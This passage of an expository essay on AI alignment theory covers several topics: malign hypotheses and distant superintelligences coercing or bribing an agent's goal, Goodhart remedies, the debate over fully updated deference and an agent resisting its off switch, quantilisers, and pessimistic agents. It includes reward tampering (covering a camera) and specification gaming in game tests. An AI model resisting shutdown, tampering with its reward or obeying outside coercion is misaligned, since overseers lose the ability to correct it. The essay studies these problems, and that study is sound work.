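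An agent whose goal comes from the distribution can't do this, because it has no separate V that gives the real world priority. If U is a weighted average of the goals that surviving programs output, and malign hypotheses have 99.9% of the weight, then their inhabitants chose 99.9% of U. A comment under *Some problems with making induction benign* notes that learning the goal from a human teacher doesn't solve the problem, because whoever controls the agent's beliefs about the teacher also controls the goal it learns.

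*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI whose goal identifies its programmers as whoever causes certain keystrokes. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the AI and supply the keystrokes itself. The superintelligence would then be the most probable cause of the keystrokes, so the AI would serve it while following its goal exactly. QACI's safeguards try to exclude this kind of forgery.

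Slepnev's goal, U = m(x), doesn't use the distribution to predict anybody, so inhabitants of another world have no answer to forge. They could bribe the agent instead. In the earlier example, engraving x at a landmark in our world adds 2^(−130) to its weight. Suppose the inhabitants of a simpler world control a place that a 110-bit program reads, and write x there only if they predict that the agent will do what they want. Obeying them then adds 2^(−110), about a million times as much as the engraving. They can't simulate an agent that has unlimited computation, but they might be able to prove what it will do, as Nesov's agent proves things about programs.

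Xu discusses the extreme case, in which people use the universal distribution to construct a utility function and let an agent apply it to the entire future. Christiano had raised this as a last resort for humanity. The decision would matter more than almost any other, which would give inhabitants of other worlds an unusually strong reason to interfere. Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent the values of some simulated world. It might also include some fraction of human values if civilisations in different worlds can bargain with one another.

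## Goal uncertainty and limited optimisation as remedies

Designers usually know that the goal they write down is only a proxy, so they could tell the agent this. It might then hold back wherever the flaws in its goal could matter. They could also keep the goal as it is and limit how hard the agent pursues it. An idealised reasoner never runs out of computation, so this limit has to be part of its rule for choosing actions.

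### What follows from knowing that U is not V

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how an agent should behave if all it knows about its goal is that Goodhart's law exists. The agent wants to maximise V = U − E, where U is the proxy, but it doesn't know E. For each plan, it can only subtract the expected value of E from U. If E and −E are always equally likely, this expected value is zero, so the agent maximises U just as it would if it didn't know about Goodhart's law.

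Suppose the agent that plans evenings has two candidates for V. Candidate A is correct, and candidate B has the same errors in the opposite direction.

| Evening | U | Candidate A | Candidate B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walk | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| A swim | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| The tracker on the dog | 15 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

If the candidates are equally likely, their average is exactly U, and the agent puts the tracker on the dog.

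Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart's law usually also know that maximising the proxy does harm. In Armstrong's example, a factory owner wants nails (V) but counts straight pieces of metal (U). A powerful agent that maximises U will make huge numbers of metal pieces that aren't nails. No factory owner wants the equivalent of candidate B, which would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails.

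Let π₀ be an ordinary plan and π* the plan that maximises U. The designers tell the agent that V is higher under π₀ than under π*. Since V = U − E, this means

E(π*) − E(π₀) > U(π*) − U(π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no plan has a higher U than π*. So if E satisfies the condition, −E fails it, and the two no longer cancel out. In the table, the ordinary plan is the walk, so the right-hand side is 15 − 6 = 9. The left-hand side is 14 for candidate A and −14 for candidate B, so the agent rejects B and goes swimming.

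A more powerful agent can reach a higher U(π*), which makes the condition stricter and rules out more candidates. Armstrong doesn't expect this fact alone to identify V.

This fact may hardly help if the agent has more plans to choose from. One commenter objected that the agent would find another plan with a high U. Suppose the agent can also score 14 points by having a washing machine shake the tracker. The walk is worth 6, and the true values of the dog and the washing machine are each 10 above or 10 below their scores, independently and with equal probability. If the agent knows that the dog is worse than the walk, the dog must be worth 5, but the washing machine is still worth 14 on average, so the agent uses the washing machine. The designers could say that *every* plan with too high a U is worse than the walk. The commenter suspected that this would just be a complicated way to specify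 a satisficer, an agent that settles for any plan that is good enough.

An agent can't tell where "too high" begins without knowing about V. In another commenter's example, U is x, V is x + 2y, and x and y together can't exceed 20. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, so V is 22. Raising x to 10 increases V to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and reduces V to 20. If y counted for half as much as x, V would rise all the way, from 7 to 20. Even if the agent knows that its proxy omits one term and that both terms draw on the same resources, it can't tell when to stop unless it also knows how much the missing term matters and how much of the resource is left.

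When designers have such knowledge, this remedy can prevent extremal and causal failures with little loss of usefulness, since the agent can still find the swim. But the designers' description of how U fails can also be mistaken.

### Why caution fades as the agent learns

An agent could try to learn what its designers left out. Yudkowsky's reply, in Arbital's article on Goodhart's Curse, distinguishes three quantities: the true values V, the formal target that the designers wrote down, and the agent's current estimate of that target. The formal target is U here. If Û is the agent's estimate of it, then

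Û − V = (Û − U) + (U − V).

The designers hope the agent will be most unsure about U where U differs most from V, so that if it is wary of uncertainty, it will avoid those places. But evidence about U reduces only the gap between Û and U.

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define U by what human brains want most. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats anything people say as evidence, including a warning that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in molecular detail and finds that, under the designers' definition, the best action is to give everybody heroin. People shout "stop", but the agent already knows everything about brains that the definition refers to, so it learns nothing new about U from the shouting.

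These invented utilities show how the change happens.

| Action | If the definition favours heroin | If it favours ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 10 | −100 |
| Help them in ordinary ways | 6 | 8 |

While the agent considers both readings equally likely, heroin has an expected utility of −45 and ordinary help has 7. Heroin becomes the better choice once the probability that the definition favours it exceeds about 96.4%. If the scan raises this probability to 99%, heroin has an expected utility of 8.9 and ordinary help has 6.0. If the true value of the heroin is −100, U − V is 110 both before and after the scan, so only the agent's uncertainty about the definition was protecting people.

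The designers could instead choose a target that the agent can never be sure about. But if no evidence bears on the target, people shouting "stop" isn't evidence about it. The designers could also make the agent so wary that it never underestimates the danger. Yudkowsky expects that such an agent might never act, or that its programmers would get tired of this and switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the agent would then find the mistakes in their definition of "safe".

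Uncertainty about U therefore helps with regressional failure, where the agent's estimate is too high by chance, though it leads to some delay and a lot of questions. It gives no lasting protection against an error in the target itself.

### The debate on fully updated deference

Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, is more optimistic about uncertain goals. In its "assistance games", an agent tries to maximise a person's utility function, which it has to infer from their behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire. The robot sees the mother barricading the door, concludes that she doesn't want the children to go, and stays at home.

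The hope is that such an agent would also be corrigible, letting people correct it or switch it off. In the article's main example, the agent thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which suggests that blue was wrong. Suppose a world full of the right product scores 100, a world full of the wrong one scores 0, and people left to themselves would score 60.

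| The agent's next step | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let the programmer switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then make it | 100 |

Without the last option, the agent accepts being switched off. The case for accepting gets stronger as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, guessing scores 0.1 on average, so being switched off is better if people left to themselves would score more than that.

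Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that once the agent has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to resist the off switch now. Making the correct utility function impossible to learn doesn't solve this, because the agent defers only because it believes that people act on that function, and if they do, it can identify the function by watching them.

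Russell replied that the example works only because the designers gave the true goal a prior probability of zero. The agent is certain that people want a world full of office supplies, and no evidence can change this. A broad enough prior avoids the problem. The universal distribution, for example, gives some weight to every computable goal, including V if V is computable. If the evidence then singles out V, the agent may be right to refuse to be switched off. Russell added that a prior could be good enough if it includes a near-copy of V but not V itself. If maximising the near-copy gave people 99.9% of the best possible result, they would probably still do far better than without help.

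Russell also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning V only moves the problem up a level. People can write an algorithm that finds the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove it correct, even though nobody can guess the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But an agent stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises an average over the remaining candidates. Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from V for any rule people currently know how to state, and the agent won't let anybody correct the rule.

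A broad prior includes V, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. In the earlier calculation for Bea, the degenerate explanations fitted her behaviour as well as the intended one and had far more weight. V would have so little weight that it would almost never affect a decision. Russell's 99.9% also describes the *result* of maximising a near-copy, and the designers can't check that result. A nearly correct goal can still cause a disaster, as at the railway junction.

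Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* says designers would like the agent to accept that its formula for handling uncertainty might be wrong, and so let people watch and correct it. If the designers represent this doubt as more candidate goals, the agent averages over those too and then stops accepting correction. The article describes this doubt as hard to formalise.

### Quantilisers: choosing from the top few per cent

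Another approach is to accept that U is flawed and stop the agent from maximising it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises one such proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected U, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to D. An agent told to reduce cancer rates could do so by giving people another fatal disease. A quantiliser is unlikely to choose this plan if D is based on human behaviour, because people would very rarely choose it.

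Its main guarantee takes two steps to prove.

1. The quantiliser takes each action in the top fraction with a probability of D(a)/q and never takes those below it. An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.
2. Let harm(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying the probability of each action by its harm and adding up gives: expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

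Nobody has to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected U.

Suppose one in every million actions people take causes a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm on the same scale as U. The expected harm under D is then 0.01. With q = 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm is at most 1. The table assumes that U is normally distributed under D, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

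| q | Average U | Maximum expected harm | U minus harm, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating people) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 10,000 | about −9,995 |

Once q is down to 0.1, each further tenfold reduction adds less than 1 to the average U but multiplies the possible harm by ten. In this example, the guarantee is best when q is about 0.026.

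If U never underestimates V, the harm can be defined as the discrepancy E. The bound then holds however heavy the tail of E is, as long as E has a finite average under D. For ordinary optimisation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the tail determines how bad Goodhart's law gets.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound gives little protection from mistakes that people often make. If owners put their tracker on the dog one evening in 10,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so one evening in 100. If they do it one evening in 100, those evenings make up the entire top 1%, and the quantiliser puts the tracker on the dog every time. Quantilisers therefore protect against extremal failures and against causal failures that result from actions people rarely take.

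The bound also holds only for a single choice. Suppose a harmful scheme needs ten steps, and a person would take each with probability 1 in 100. The person would complete the scheme with probability 10^(−20), but a quantiliser that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 could complete it every time. The designers can avoid this by having the quantiliser choose a complete plan at the start, but then it achieves less. If a plan consists of 100 independent decisions, each with the normal distribution above, choosing from the top 1% at every decision gives an average total U of about 267, while choosing from the top 1% of complete plans gives about 27.

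Another gap appears when U can underestimate V, as it does for the swim. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on U, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden benefits and harms both have no limit, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy D exactly. If only the harms have a limit, either copying D or maximising U has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

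Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards. In a pinball game, agents could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilisers. The quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the experiments support quantilisers over maximisers but not the theory's account of when quantilisers work best. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

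A quantiliser's behaviour also depends on D, the distribution it picks from. For an idealised reasoner, designers might obtain D by feeding a record of a person into the universal distribution. If malign hypotheses dominate the result, quantilising offers no protection. A quantiliser with a good D is safer, but it can't use a brilliant plan that nobody would have thought of.

### Agents that assume the worst

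A pessimistic agent considers several hypotheses and chooses the action with the best worst case. In the example with two candidate goals, the worst case is 5 for the walk, −8 for the swim and 0 for the dog. The pessimist therefore chooses the walk, even if nobody has told it that maximising U does harm. It avoids the dog but also misses the swim, which was the best option.

The same trade-off occurs wherever people act on uncertain predictions, as in medicine. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the two extremes. Avoiding all action is safe but useless, while maximising expected utility risks very bad outcomes.

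*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* sets out a version for agents that learn from reward. The agent starts with a weight for each model of the world and updates these weights as AIXI does. It then selects models, starting with the heaviest, until together they have more than a fraction β of the total weight. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

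Suppose the agent thinks its reward is 1,024 times as likely to come from the number its camera records as from the number on the magic box. This gives the camera hypothesis 99.9% of the weight. Holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera would earn 1 under the camera hypothesis and 0 under the box hypothesis, while honest work would earn 0.6 under both. If β is 0.99, the agent considers only the camera hypothesis and holds up the paper. If β is 0.9995, it must also consider the box hypothesis, under which the paper earns nothing, so it works honestly.

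An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person. At each step the agent may ask the mentor to choose the action. It is more likely to ask when it thinks the mentor could earn much more than the agent's own worst case, and it always asks when every policy has a worst case of 0. Over time it asks less often, and its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. It can do better if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2. The agent will then choose the better action more than half the time in the long run.

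The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. It assumes that a model within the agent's limits on time and memory can detect such an event. The proof constructs a pessimistic copy of the true world.

1. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until X happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Before X happens, both make the same predictions, so evidence never favours one over the other.
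3. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models that the agent considers. Causing X then has a worst case of 0.
4. The agent chooses something with a better worst case, or asks the mentor if nothing has one.

Misleading evidence could reduce the weight of the true world and its copy until the agent ignores the copy. Allowing for this, the probability that the agent ever causes X before the mentor does is at most

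(1 − β) / (starting weight of the copy).

The designers don't have to describe X or even think of it, so pessimism is well suited to extremal failures and new forms of tampering. But β has to be extremely high. Suppose the true world takes 500 bits to specify and detecting X takes another 100, giving the copy a weight of 2^(−600). To keep the risk below 1%, 1 − β can be at most about 2^(−607). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains weight. If the true world reaches a weight of 1/2, 1 − β can be as large as about 2^(−108).

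With a β that high, the agent may avoid anything new, good or bad. The first cure for a disease is also an event that has never happened, and if detecting it takes no more than 100 bits, the same β will usually stop the agent from producing the cure unless the mentor does so first. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful pessimistic agent, and they don't say how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Their results also assume that the agent's models include the true world, which may be false if the world contains the agent.

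Pessimism can also make adversarial failures worse. Suppose an ordinary hypothesis has 99% of the weight, and a malign one with the other 1% gives the agent a reward of 0 unless it obeys. Honest work earns 0.6 under the ordinary hypothesis, and obeying earns 0.1 under both. An agent that maximises expected reward works honestly, because honest work has an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. A pessimist with a β of 0.995 has to consider both hypotheses, so it obeys, because honest work has a worst case of 0. If obeying would involve something unprecedented, a pessimistic copy could reduce the worst case of obeying to 0 as well, and the agent would ask its mentor. But if obeying only means sitting idle, which the agent has often done before, it may obey without asking.
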